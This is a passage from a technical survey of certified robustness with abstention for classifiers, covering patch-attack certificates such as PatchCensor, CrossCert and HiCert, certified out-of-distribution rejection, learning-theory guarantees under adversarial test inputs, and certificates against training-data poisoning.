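Small fields of view make a network less accurate because no feature covers the whole object. PatchCensor instead uses a Vision Transformer, a network that divides the image into blocks and combines information from all of them. It hides a region by stopping the other blocks from using the blocks in that region, which requires no retraining. The model answers only if every masked prediction matches the unmasked one, which is the PatchGuard++ rule with $\tau = 0$.

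Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 67.1% on ImageNet for 2% patches and a clean accuracy of 81.8%, which is the network's accuracy before any warnings. Under the agreement rule, the model answers a clean image correctly only if the network also labels every masked copy correctly, which is the same condition a certificate requires. The model would therefore answer 67.1% of clean images correctly and withhold the rest of the network's correct labels.

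The agreement rule also guarantees that if two images differ by one patch and the model answers both, it gives them the same answer. Some mask covers the whole difference, so applying it to either image produces the same masked copy. The model answers each image only if the image's label matches that copy's label, so the two answers must match. This is global robustness, with the allowed change defined by one patch instead of a distance.

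Clean images on which the model abstains have no protection, as with global robustness at twice the certified radius. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign. The network labels the sign correctly but labels some of its masked copies "100 km/h", so the model abstains under the agreement rule. The right patch makes the network label the image and all its masked copies "100 km/h", so the model gives that wrong answer.

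The only guarantee for every answer is that the network gives the same label to some masked copy of the clean image. This is weaker than the certify-or-abstain guarantee for a norm ball, where each answer matches the network's label for the clean image itself. To get the stronger guarantee for patches, the system would have to prove that no possible patch could change its label for the received image.

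### Detecting a patch and recovering the label

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define the two aims formally. Let $g(x)$ be the label that the system outputs. A clean image $x$ has certified detection if every patched version whose label changes triggers a warning:

$$g(x') \ne g(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{warning on } x', \qquad \text{for all } x' \in U(x).$$

It has certified recovery if no patch can change the label at all:

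$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in U(x).$$

Both definitions compare the label with the system's own label for the clean image, so an image that keeps the same wrong label can satisfy either definition.

CrossCert achieves recovery with a modified version of PatchCleanser, an earlier method that applies masks in pairs:

1. Make one copy of the image for each mask and classify the copies. If they all get the same label, return it.
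2. Otherwise, take each copy and apply every mask to it a second time. If all the doubly masked versions of one copy get the same label, return that label.
3. If no copy passes, return the most common label from step 1 with a warning.

A clean image qualifies if every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself, gives the same label $y$. The label then stays $y$ under attack because, for any copy of the patched image, one of the second masks hides the patch. The result is a doubly masked version of the clean image, so its label is $y$. If all versions of a copy agree, they must therefore agree on $y$. When the first mask already hides the patch, all versions do agree, so step 2 always finds an answer. By the same reasoning, if the copies agree in step 1, their label is $y$.

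The other half of CrossCert classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most 10 pieces, it can switch at most 10 votes from the leading label to a rival, so a label that leads by more than 20 votes will still win. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label and warns if the vote gives a different one. When both methods certify recovery of the same label, an attacker can neither change the answer nor trigger a warning. Zhou and colleagues call such an image "certifiably unwavering".

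On ImageNet with 2% patches, CrossCert labelled 81.8% of clean images correctly. Of all images, 63.2% were correctly labelled with certified detection, and 57.8% with certified recovery. For 39.5%, the label was correct and CrossCert certified that no such patch could change it or trigger a warning. ViP, another system based on the agreement rule, reached 74.0% for certified detection in the same tests. CrossCert is therefore the better choice only if a forced warning would do real harm, for example by stopping an automatic process.

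### Why halving the radius does not work for patches

For norm balls, we could double the protected radius by using a point halfway between two inputs. This doesn't work for patches measured by width. Suppose a clean and a received image differ at all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 square. An image halfway between them would have to differ from each only within a 16 × 16 square. Two such squares contain at most 512 pixels, but at each of the 1,024 pixels the halfway image must differ from at least one of the other two, so no such image exists. Proofs against 16-pixel patches at both images therefore give no guarantee against a 32-pixel patch.

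Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification at half the radius also fails for patches. It searches near the received image for one that the detector does not reject. If an attacker changes one 16-pixel patch, the search can find an image that differs from the clean one in two opposite corners. No single 32-pixel patch covers both corners, so the detector's guarantee doesn't apply.

Both arguments do work if distance is measured by the number of patches of a fixed size. An image with only one of two patches is one patch away from both the clean image and the fully attacked one. A system that detects any two patches can therefore, given unlimited time, classify correctly under one. PatchCleanser is a practical example. To recover the label under one patch, it requires the predicted label to be the same under every pair of masks. A detector that applies two masks at a time needs the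 same condition to detect two patches. With 36 masks there are only 630 different pairs, so this doesn't require an intractable search.

### HiCert and misclassified images

A definition based on changes in the label excludes attacks that make a model give a wrong answer it would otherwise have withheld. Suppose a model misreads a cliff warning as a "no limit" sign but abstains. A patch that makes the model answer "no limit" causes a dangerous mistake without changing the label. HiCert (Zhou et al., 2025) aims to flag every wrong label, whether or not the attack caused it.

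The earlier rules could do this only when every masked copy of the clean image got the true label. For a network with 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, this was true of just one of the 8,751 misclassified images. HiCert uses the confidence of the masked predictions to cover more of them:

- A clean image with true label $y$ passes if every masked copy with a label other than $y$ has a confidence below $\tau$.
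- The model warns about a received image if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, or if any masked copy has a confidence below $\tau$.

Suppose a clean image passes and an attacker adds a patch that makes the model label it wrongly. The masked copy that hides the patch is identical to a masked copy of the clean image. If that copy's label is $y$, it contradicts the wrong label and the model warns. If its label is not $y$, its confidence is below $\tau$, which also triggers a warning. Leaving the image unchanged counts as a possible attack too, so the model always warns about a clean image that passes but is misclassified.

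To get the guarantee, the model must withhold many answers. The table gives results for ImageNet with 2% patches, using the same network for every rule. Certified accuracy counts only images that the network labels correctly. The last column gives the share of images that fail the check, which is an upper bound on how often any single patch could produce a wrong answer.

| Rule | Clean images answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Withheld | Certified accuracy | Images on which a patch might obtain a wrong answer |
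|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, $\tau$ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 17.2% | 0.8% | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 14.1% | 8.0% | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| All masks agree | 69.3% | 6.6% | 24.1% | 69.3% | 30.7% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 3.7% | 34.9% | 77.9% | 18.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 1.1% | 56.5% | 82.0% | 6.2% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.9 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 2.5% |

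At a threshold of 0.5, PatchGuard++ answers 77.9% of clean images correctly and certifies 61.4%, while HiCert has these two figures reversed. For correctly labelled images, PatchGuard++ answers whenever no masked copy confidently disagrees, and certifies when every masked copy confidently agrees. HiCert answers only under the second, stricter condition and certifies under the first, so it certifies more images but withholds more correct answers.

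Zhou and colleagues emphasise that HiCert narrows the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for ViP. They get this result at $\tau = 0.9$, where the model issues a warning on 83.4% of the clean images the network labels correctly. A threshold of 0.5 looks more useful. Compared with the agreement rule, it lowers the share of images answered correctly by 7.9 points and reduces the share open to attack from 30.7% to at most 18.4%.

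Zhou and colleagues also ran a real patch attack with full access to the network. With 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, it defeated the agreement rule on almost all the images that lacked a certificate. Certificates under this rule therefore miss few safe images, unlike many norm-ball certificates, whose bounds can be very loose. At each of three patch sizes, the attack succeeded against HiCert on fewer than a fifth of the images.

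Images that fail HiCert even at 0.9 tend to be of two kinds. Some contain two objects, and the network names one when the mask hides the other. Others contain a single object whose meaning changes when the mask covers part of it. A better network might not help with the first kind, because either label is reasonable. Running time is less of a problem, since the main version uses 36 masks and takes 0.16 seconds per image, whereas randomized smoothing may need thousands of runs of the network.

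Like the certificate for a learned reject class, this one requires the true label of a clean image. The last column therefore describes attacks on images like those in the test set, not the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

### Inputs from outside the training distribution

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object has to give one of those ten labels even to an image of something else. The certify-or-abstain rule doesn't prevent this, because it accepts the label "dog" for a chimpanzee if every nearby image gets the same label. A confidence threshold might reject the chimpanzee, but an attacker can raise the confidence by changing the image slightly.

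Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, certify the rejection instead of the label. Their method, GOOD, gives a provable upper limit on the softmax confidence at every point within an $\ell_\infty$ ball around an out-of-distribution image. If this limit is below the threshold for answering, no change to the image within the ball can make the model answer.

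The proof uses interval bounds like those for a learned reject class. For each pair of classes $k$ and $l$, the certifier computes a number $u_{kl}$ that the difference $f_k - f_l$ can't exceed anywhere in the ball, with $u_{kk} = 0$. The softmax formula then gives

$$\max_{x' \in U(x)} \max_k\, p_k(x') \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, the confidence can't be lower than 10%, and if no two logits can differ by more than 1, it stays below about 23%. If they can differ by 5, the limit is about 94%, which is too high to guarantee a rejection at a threshold of 90%. For one chimpanzee photograph, GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% at a radius of 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

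To make the limits tight, Bitterwolf and colleagues add a large collection of varied photographs to the ordinary labelled training data and penalise large values of $u_{kl}$ on those photographs. Some of the photographs show objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on these also lowers the network's confidence on CIFAR-10 images. A variant therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the photographs with the lowest limits, such as the lowest 80%.

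The measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing would score 50%. The guaranteed AUC uses the proven upper limit on the confidence for each unfamiliar image. The table compares GOOD with Outlier Exposure, a standard method that trains a model to give low confidence on the same photographs, but not on slightly altered versions of them. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

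| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Method | Accuracy | AUC without attack | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | GOOD, all photographs | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD, 80% of photographs | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
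| MNIST digits | Letters | 0.3 | GOOD, all photographs | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

The guarantee is nearly perfect when the unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones, as with house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects, but weak when they look similar. For CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUC is 42.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the proof doesn't rule out that attacked images usually get higher confidence than genuine ones. Applying the penalty to all photographs raises the guaranteed AUC to 54.2%, but lowers the AUC without an attack to 70.0%. The network separates unaltered letters from digits very well, but the certificate guarantees almost nothing when the letters are altered.

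GOOD loses very little accuracy compared with certified classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues contrast its 90.1% on CIFAR-10 with 71.2% for a classifier trained for certified labels at 2/255. However, GOOD's certificate covers a different property, low confidence around unfamiliar images. An attacker who starts from a photograph of a dog may still obtain a confident "cat", because the certificate doesn't guarantee a stable label around familiar images.

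The limits also apply to test images that the developer already knows are unfamiliar. For an image received in deployment, proving that the model would also have answered the original requires a lower limit on the confidence throughout the surrounding ball, which GOOD doesn't compute.

### Text and retrieved documents

The masking proofs assume nothing about images except that some mask removes everything the attacker wrote. The agreement rule should therefore also work for a text classifier if the attacker can overwrite at most, say, five consecutive words. The system would blank out each run of five words in turn and answer only if the label never changed. If a classifier bases its label on ten retrieved documents and the attacker controls one, the system could leave out each document in turn. In both cases, if a clean input passes the check, any attacked version of it can yield only the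 original label or an abstention.

This guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords a whole text, because no mask hides all the changes. For a model that writes free text, the developer must also decide when two differently worded answers agree. Huang and colleagues suggest that their masks could be adapted to other tasks, but they tested only images and noted that researchers had formally defined patch attacks for vision but not for language. Zhou and colleagues leave text classification with HiCert to future work.

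### Threat models compared

Each certificate in the table requires a perturbation set, which specifies in advance the changes an attacker can make to an input. Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs don't use one.

| What the attacker may do | Method | What the proof guarantees | Which inputs it concerns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the whole input within a norm ball | Certify-or-abstain | Every answer is the base classifier's label for the clean input | Each received input that gets an answer | Larger changes such as patches, rotation and lighting; unfamiliar inputs with stable labels |
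| Overwrite one region of limited size | PatchGuard++ | The correct label or an alert | Clean test images that pass the check | Larger or additional patches; images that fail the check |
| Overwrite one region of limited size | PatchCensor | Two images one patch apart never get different answers | All pairs of images | Clean images on which the model abstains |
| Overwrite one region of limited size | CrossCert, unwavering images | The same label, with no warning | Clean images that pass both recovery checks | Stable wrong labels; images that fail either check |
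| Overwrite one region of limited size, or change nothing | HiCert | Every wrong label triggers a warning | Clean test images that pass, including misclassified ones | Images that fail the check; frequent warnings on correct labels |
| Change an unfamiliar image within an $\ell_\infty$ ball | GOOD | The confidence stays below a computed limit | Test images known to be unfamiliar | Altered versions of familiar images; unfamiliar images with high limits |

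## Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs and for corrupted training data

A guarantee does not need a perturbation set if it makes strong enough assumptions about the labels. Learning theorists have studied attackers who may submit any input, assuming that the correct labels follow a rule from a known and fairly simple class. Most of the resulting guarantees limit the number of wrong answers over many inputs but prove nothing about any single answer.

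### Why the learner needs to see the test inputs first

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, start from $n$ labelled training examples drawn from some distribution. The attacker sees the trained classifier and can replace any number of $n$ ordinary test inputs with his own. A single function $f$ from a known class gives the correct label for every input.

A learner that must answer every input can't have a useful guarantee when the test inputs are arbitrary. If all the training inputs are the same photograph, their labels give no information about other photographs. Even with more varied training data, the classifier will usually misclassify some input, and the attacker can fill the test set with copies of it.

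The option to abstain is not enough if the learner fixes its rule for abstaining in advance, because the attacker can then repeat a mistake that the rule lets through, as he can against a confidence threshold. The learner therefore needs the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to answer, so that it can abstain on a suspicious cluster. This suits systems that work in batches, such as one that checks a day's uploaded images overnight.

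### Learning an interval

Suppose the correct label is "positive" inside an unknown interval of numbers and "negative" outside it. The training examples are positive at 4, 5 and 6 and negative at 2 and 9. Every interval that fits these examples contains all the numbers from 4 to 6 and no number that is 2 or less, or 9 or more. A learner that abstains on numbers between 2 and 4 or between 6 and 9 can therefore label all other numbers without mistakes, whatever inputs the attacker submits.

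The problem is harder if all the training examples are negative. The interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, so a learner allowed no mistakes would have to abstain on every new number. Goldwasser and colleagues instead allow up to $k$ mistakes. The learner abstains in every gap that contains more than $k$ test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so at most $k$ answers can be wrong.

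With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and $k = 100$, at most 1% of the test inputs get a wrong answer. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs each, so the learner abstains in less than 1% of the gaps. If these gaps were of typical width, about 1% of ordinary inputs would fall in them, but an attacker who concentrates test inputs in the widest gaps can raise that share to between 5% and 6%. A smaller $k$ would allow fewer mistakes but more abstentions.

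### Rejecting inputs on which plausible classifiers disagree

The general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that labels every training example correctly.
2. Among all the other classifiers in the class that also do so, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

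The true function $f$ also fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the algorithm could have picked $f$ and would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. The rejected region is therefore fairly simple, and it contains no training examples, so it is unlikely to contain many ordinary inputs.

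The bound depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For intervals $d$ is 2, because no interval can label three numbers positive, negative, positive. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of test inputs that get a wrong answer is at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d \log_2 2n}{n}} + \frac{\log_2 (1/\delta)}{n},$$

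and so is the share of the original, unaltered test inputs that the algorithm would reject. For intervals with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to 7.7%. With a million examples it falls to 0.9%.

The first of these figures bounds mistakes as a share of all test inputs, not just those answered, so it is not a selective risk. If the attacker's inputs lead the algorithm to reject 9,000 of 10,000, the bound still allows 770 mistakes among the 1,000 answers. A better algorithm cannot improve the bound much in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes any learner has errors and rejections of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas without an attacker the error can be as low as about $d/n$.

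The assumption about $f$ is also demanding. If the best classifier in the class mislabels a share $\eta$ of inputs, the best possible guarantee is on the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, so an unavoidable error of 1% becomes roughly 10%. Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling of their training images, which makes $d$ larger than $n$ and the bound larger than 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues got encouraging results on handwritten letters with a variant that ignores the labels, but they present this as a proof of concept.

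### A fixed price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller fixed amount $\alpha$ for an abstention. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and works out what the total charge would be if that one were true. It then chooses the probability of abstaining on each test input so that the worst of these totals is as low as possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average charge per test input is at most

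$$\alpha \cdot (\text{share of test inputs altered}) + \frac{2d \log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals with the same numbers as before, the second term is 0.007. If each abstention adds a loss of 0.1 and the attacker alters 20% of the inputs, the bound is 0.027 per input. The first term is the loss of a learner that knows which inputs the attacker altered and abstains on exactly those.

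The better rate is possible because the algorithm doesn't have to limit wrong answers and rejections separately. An average charge of 0.027 might mean that 27% of inputs get no answer or that 2.7% get a wrong one. Suppose again that all the training examples are negative and that $h$ answers "negative" everywhere. The attacker puts 500 test inputs into each of 20 gaps. Abstaining on all 10,000 would give an average charge of 0.1, but answering all of them would give at most 0.05, because the interval can lie in only one gap. The algorithm therefore answers them all, although 500 answers may be wrong. This is sensible if the charges reflect the real harm, but no individual answer is proven correct.

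### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives rather than wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers a stream of $T$ inputs, any number of which an attacker may insert. The learner answers or abstains on each input and then sees its correct label, even if the attacker inserted that input.

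A wrong answer always counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the attacker did not insert the input. If abstentions on inserted inputs also counted, an attacker could raise the error count by inserting more of them. The learner is not told which inputs the attacker inserted, so it can count its wrong answers but not the abstentions that count as errors.

Suppose the label is positive above an unknown threshold, and the learner has so far seen negatives up to 0.3 and positives from 0.5. An attacker who always picks inputs from the remaining gap can make a learner that never abstains err on a fixed share of all inputs. A learner that abstains inside the gap is never wrong. The attacker's inputs can only narrow the gap, because their labels are correct. The $n$-th ordinary input therefore falls inside the gap only if it is the closest ordinary input so far on its side of the threshold,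 which happens with probability at most $2/n$. Over 10,000 ordinary inputs, the learner abstains on fewer than 20 of them on average.

In this example, if the labels follow a threshold, every answer is certain to be correct, because all the thresholds that fit the data agree on it. This is a stronger guarantee than a robustness certificate can provide.

For intervals, a learner that answers only when certain again abstains almost everywhere. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner answer whenever the nearest earlier inputs on both sides have the same label. With a single interval, this rule makes at most one mistake in the whole sequence, because the first mistake shows where the interval is, but the user who receives that wrong answer gets no warning. The number of ordinary inputs on which the learner abstains grows only with $\log T$.

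### Making every mistake informative

For other classes, Goel and colleagues' learner tracks $\rho_k$, the probability that the classifiers still consistent with the labels can label $k$ fresh ordinary inputs in every possible way. The learner computes what $\rho_k$ would become if the received input were positive and if it were negative. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the label with the larger value. Each wrong answer then cuts $\rho_k$ by at least 40%, so the learner can't make many mistakes before $\rho_k$ is negligible and it moves on to $k - 1$. Abstentions on ordinary inputs are rare because both values can stay high for many of them only if the remaining classifiers can often label $k+1$ ordinary inputs in every possible way too.

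The expected totals are at most $d^2 \ln T$ mistakes and $6d$ abstentions on ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve on this by combining all values of $k$ into one quantity:

$$\Theta_\beta = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k.$$

With $\beta = T$, their learner makes at most $d \ln(1+T)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average. For $d = 10$ and a million inputs, the limit on mistakes falls from about 1,400 to 480, and the limit on abstentions falls from 60 to 2.

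*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the original proofs and extends the threshold example to labels with random errors. These errors make the problem harder because a single label no longer rules out any threshold with certainty.

Both general learners need to know the distribution of ordinary inputs, which is rarely realistic. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that learners can do worse without this knowledge. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, any learner that lacks it must make on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ errors, counting mistakes and abstentions together. The attacker divides the sequence into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, of which only one, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs. The learner can't tell which. Whenever it abstains, there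 is a chance of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ that the input was ordinary, and whenever it answers, it has about the same chance of being wrong, so the errors add up to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ inputs.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension $d$ when the distribution is unknown, with errors of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring $d$ and logarithms. Blanchard and colleagues have since reduced this to $\sqrt{dT}$. Their learner can also accept more mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions, or the reverse, and they prove that no learner can achieve a better trade-off in general.

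These last results assume that the attacker chooses all his inputs before the sequence starts. Blanchard and colleagues cover attackers who react to the learner's answers, but only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. In two dimensions, their bound on errors contains the factor $2^5 \ln^5 T$, where $T$ is the number of inputs. This factor is about 16 million when $T$ is one million, so the bound exceeds the number of inputs unless its unstated constant is very small.

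All these learners also need feedback on whether their answers were right. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and receives the correct answer moments later. In a diagnostic system, that feedback may take months or never arrive.

### An attacker who can't choose the direction

A small change to an image can move the network's internal features a long way. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts no limit on how far the attacker can move the features. In the simplest version, the attacker can move them any distance along a line in a random direction through their original position. More generally, the attacker can move them anywhere within a random subspace through that position. The correct label stays the same.

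A classifier that never abstains fails against this attacker. It must label every point in the feature space, so at least one class occupies no more than half of any very large ball. An example of that class lies close to the centre relative to the ball's size, so there is a nearly one-half probability that a random direction leads to a point with a different label. Balcan and colleagues prove that the attack can succeed in this way for nearly all examples of at least one class, however far apart the classes are.

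The model can give the label of the nearest training example if it is within a distance $\tau$ and abstain otherwise. The attacker then has to pass within $\tau$ of a training example with the wrong label. If there is one at distance 10 and $\tau$ is 1, the probability that a random line passes close enough is 6.4% in two dimensions, 0.5% in three, and below one in a billion in ten. Even with 50,000 such examples in ten dimensions, the attacker's chance of success is less than 0.002%. A smaller $\tau$ lowers it further but makes the model abstain more often on ordinary inputs.

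The guarantee holds only if the attack direction is random. An attacker who can choose the direction can move the features straight toward a training example from another class. Balcan and colleagues suggest that their attack model may describe changes to global properties such as brightness or rotation. It describes PGD poorly, because PGD computes the most damaging direction. The bound also depends on the unattacked features and their distance to the other classes, so a deployed system can't compute it for the input it receives.

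### Total errors and the one answer an attacker wants

An attacker may also tamper with the training data (poisoning). A bound on total errors does not rule out a successful attack on a chosen answer. For half-planes, which classify points by which side of a straight line they are on, earlier researchers showed that an attacker can force a mistake on a chosen test input by adding correctly labelled training examples. Edelman and Goel still prove a bound of about $T^{2/3}$ errors for half-planes in the sequential setting. An attacker who inserts thousands of examples to make one answer wrong adds only one mistake to the total, provided the learner classifies the inserted examples correctly or abstains on them.

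A guarantee about overall accuracy does not protect a person whose parole depends on a single prediction that an attacker has changed. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, therefore argues for certifying individual predictions. The certificate proves that the label for one input would have been the same if an attacker had altered up to a stated number of training examples. The label may still be wrong, with or without such an attack.

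The method applies smoothing to the whole training procedure. It flips training labels at random, rather than adding noise to pixels, and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. Training thousands of networks for every prediction would be too slow, so the method keeps a fixed set of features and fits only a linear classifier on top. A formula can then bound the vote without sampling, which makes the certificate deterministic. On the task of distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, an ordinary network did worse than guessing once 4% of the training labels had been flipped, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%.

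### Abstaining when too few alterations would change the answer

Another method divides the training examples into groups, trains one model on each group and takes a vote. If training involves no randomness, replacing one example within its group changes one model and therefore at most one vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) proves a general version of this certificate. If $n_A$ models vote for the leading label, $n_B$ vote for the runner-up and the leading label wins ties, the result survives

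$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed votes. In a graph, such as a network of linked users, one alteration may affect several models, and the number of alterations the prediction can survive shrinks accordingly.

To extend the certify-or-abstain rule to poisoning, the developer chooses a number $s$ of altered examples that the system should withstand. It answers only if the certificate covers at least $s$. With 100 models and one vote per alteration, this gives:

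| Votes for the leading label | Votes for the runner-up | Alterations certified | Output if $s$ = 10 | Output if $s$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 26 | 22 | label | label |
| 60 | 35 | 12 | label | ⊥ |
| 48 | 41 | 3 | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The argument for a norm ball also applies with training sets in place of images, even though the received training set may already contain the attacker's changes. If the attacker replaced at most $s$ examples, every served answer is the label the same procedure would have given after training on clean data.

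The certificate assumes that the test input is unmodified. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that a particular mark in a test image triggers the wrong label. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) points out that a certificate against backdoors has to cover the poisoned training data and the mark together.

### Certifying that the answer is correct

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) gives a stronger guarantee. For each input, the learner returns a label and the largest amount of corruption under which that label is certain to be correct, provided the true function belongs to a known class. A user who expects at most $s$ corrupted examples can ignore any label whose guarantee covers fewer than $s$.

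Suppose the class consists of thresholds, and the received training set has 12 examples at or below 8 labelled "positive". If the correct label for 8 were "negative", the true threshold would be above 8 and all 12 of those labels would be wrong. The answer "positive" is therefore correct if the attacker corrupted at most 11 examples. If only two of the positive examples are at or below 5.5, the same answer for 5.5 is guaranteed only if the attacker corrupted at most one. A user who wants protection against five corrupted examples would accept the answer for 8 but not the one for 5.5.

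This fails for flexible classes. If the class also contained thresholds with an exception at any single number, a classifier with an exception at 8 could fit all the training data, and the learner would have to abstain at 8 even without an attacker. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024, revised 2025) addresses this problem with a definition that also accounts for the complexity of the classifiers. A needlessly complicated alternative then no longer forces the learner to abstain, but the guarantee depends on the true function being simple enough.

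Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest number of flipped training labels that would change one prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. They compute lower and upper bounds instead, and a valid lower bound is enough for the certify-or-abstain rule. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers sound and complete certificates for standard training, but its method takes a long time to run, as complete certifiers usually do.

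More computing power wouldn't remove every obstacle. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) shows that in some learning problems, an attacker who controls only one training example in a thousand can make an otherwise successful learner fail on almost any input he targets. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. For such problems, a developer can hope to certify answers only against a number of corrupted examples that grows more slowly than the training set.

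## Errors and refusals that the certificate permits

Even when a sound certifier works as intended, the model may give a stable wrong answer, or an attacker may stop it from giving a correct one. The usual published figures limit the first failure better than the second.

### Robust but wrong answers

Robust inaccuracy at radius $r$ is the share of inputs on which the base classifier is locally robust but gives the wrong label:

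$$\Pr\big[\,F(x) \ne y \;\text{ and }\; F \text{ is locally robust at } x \text{ at radius } r\,\big].$$

Under the certify-or-abstain rule, the user gets a wrong answer on every such input that the certifier recognises as robust, even without an attack.

Training for robustness can add to the problem. Leino and colleagues use a two-part loss whose robustness part takes the predicted label as correct, whatever the true label is. If the network labels a training picture of a cat "dog", this part rewards a wider margin around "dog", and only the accuracy part penalizes the mistake.

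In *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, Merkli, Bielik and colleagues (2022) report that robustly trained models are often robust and wrong, which gives users a false sense of safety. They therefore train for high robust accuracy and low robust inaccuracy. If this works, the network is stable mainly where it is right, so an unstable label is a reason to abstain. Inputs with unstable labels can go to another model, as in the two-network systems described earlier.

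Merkli and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a pre-trained model on CIFAR-10 from 26.2% to 87.8% for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 1/255. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 97.8% to 98.0%, whereas robust training usually lowers it. The robust accuracies are empirical, not certified, so a stronger attack might reduce the 87.8%. The radius is also small, allowing each colour value to change by at most one intensity step.

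Some wrong answers reflect doubt about the label itself. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured this doubt using several people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They defined an image's label uncertainty as 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% chose the official label "cat" and 35% chose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.75. A value of 1 means the most popular alternative tied with the official label, and 2 means everyone chose the same alternative.

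The images that leading models got wrong had much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen ones. Zhang and Evans suggest abstaining when label uncertainty is high. That might remove some robust but wrong answers, which a robustness certificate can't identify. But nobody has labelled a new image, so the system would have to predict its label uncertainty, and an attacker could target the predictor.

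### What clean accuracy and VRA imply

The GloRo Net for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 77.0% and a VRA of 58.4% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. If it abstained whenever it couldn't certify a label at that radius, then without an attack it would answer 58.4% of the test images correctly and withhold correct labels on 18.6%. It would mislabel the other 23.0%, but the two published figures don't show how many of those labels it would certify. The selective risk could therefore be anywhere from zero, if it certified none of them, to 28.3% with coverage of 81.4%, if it certified all of them.

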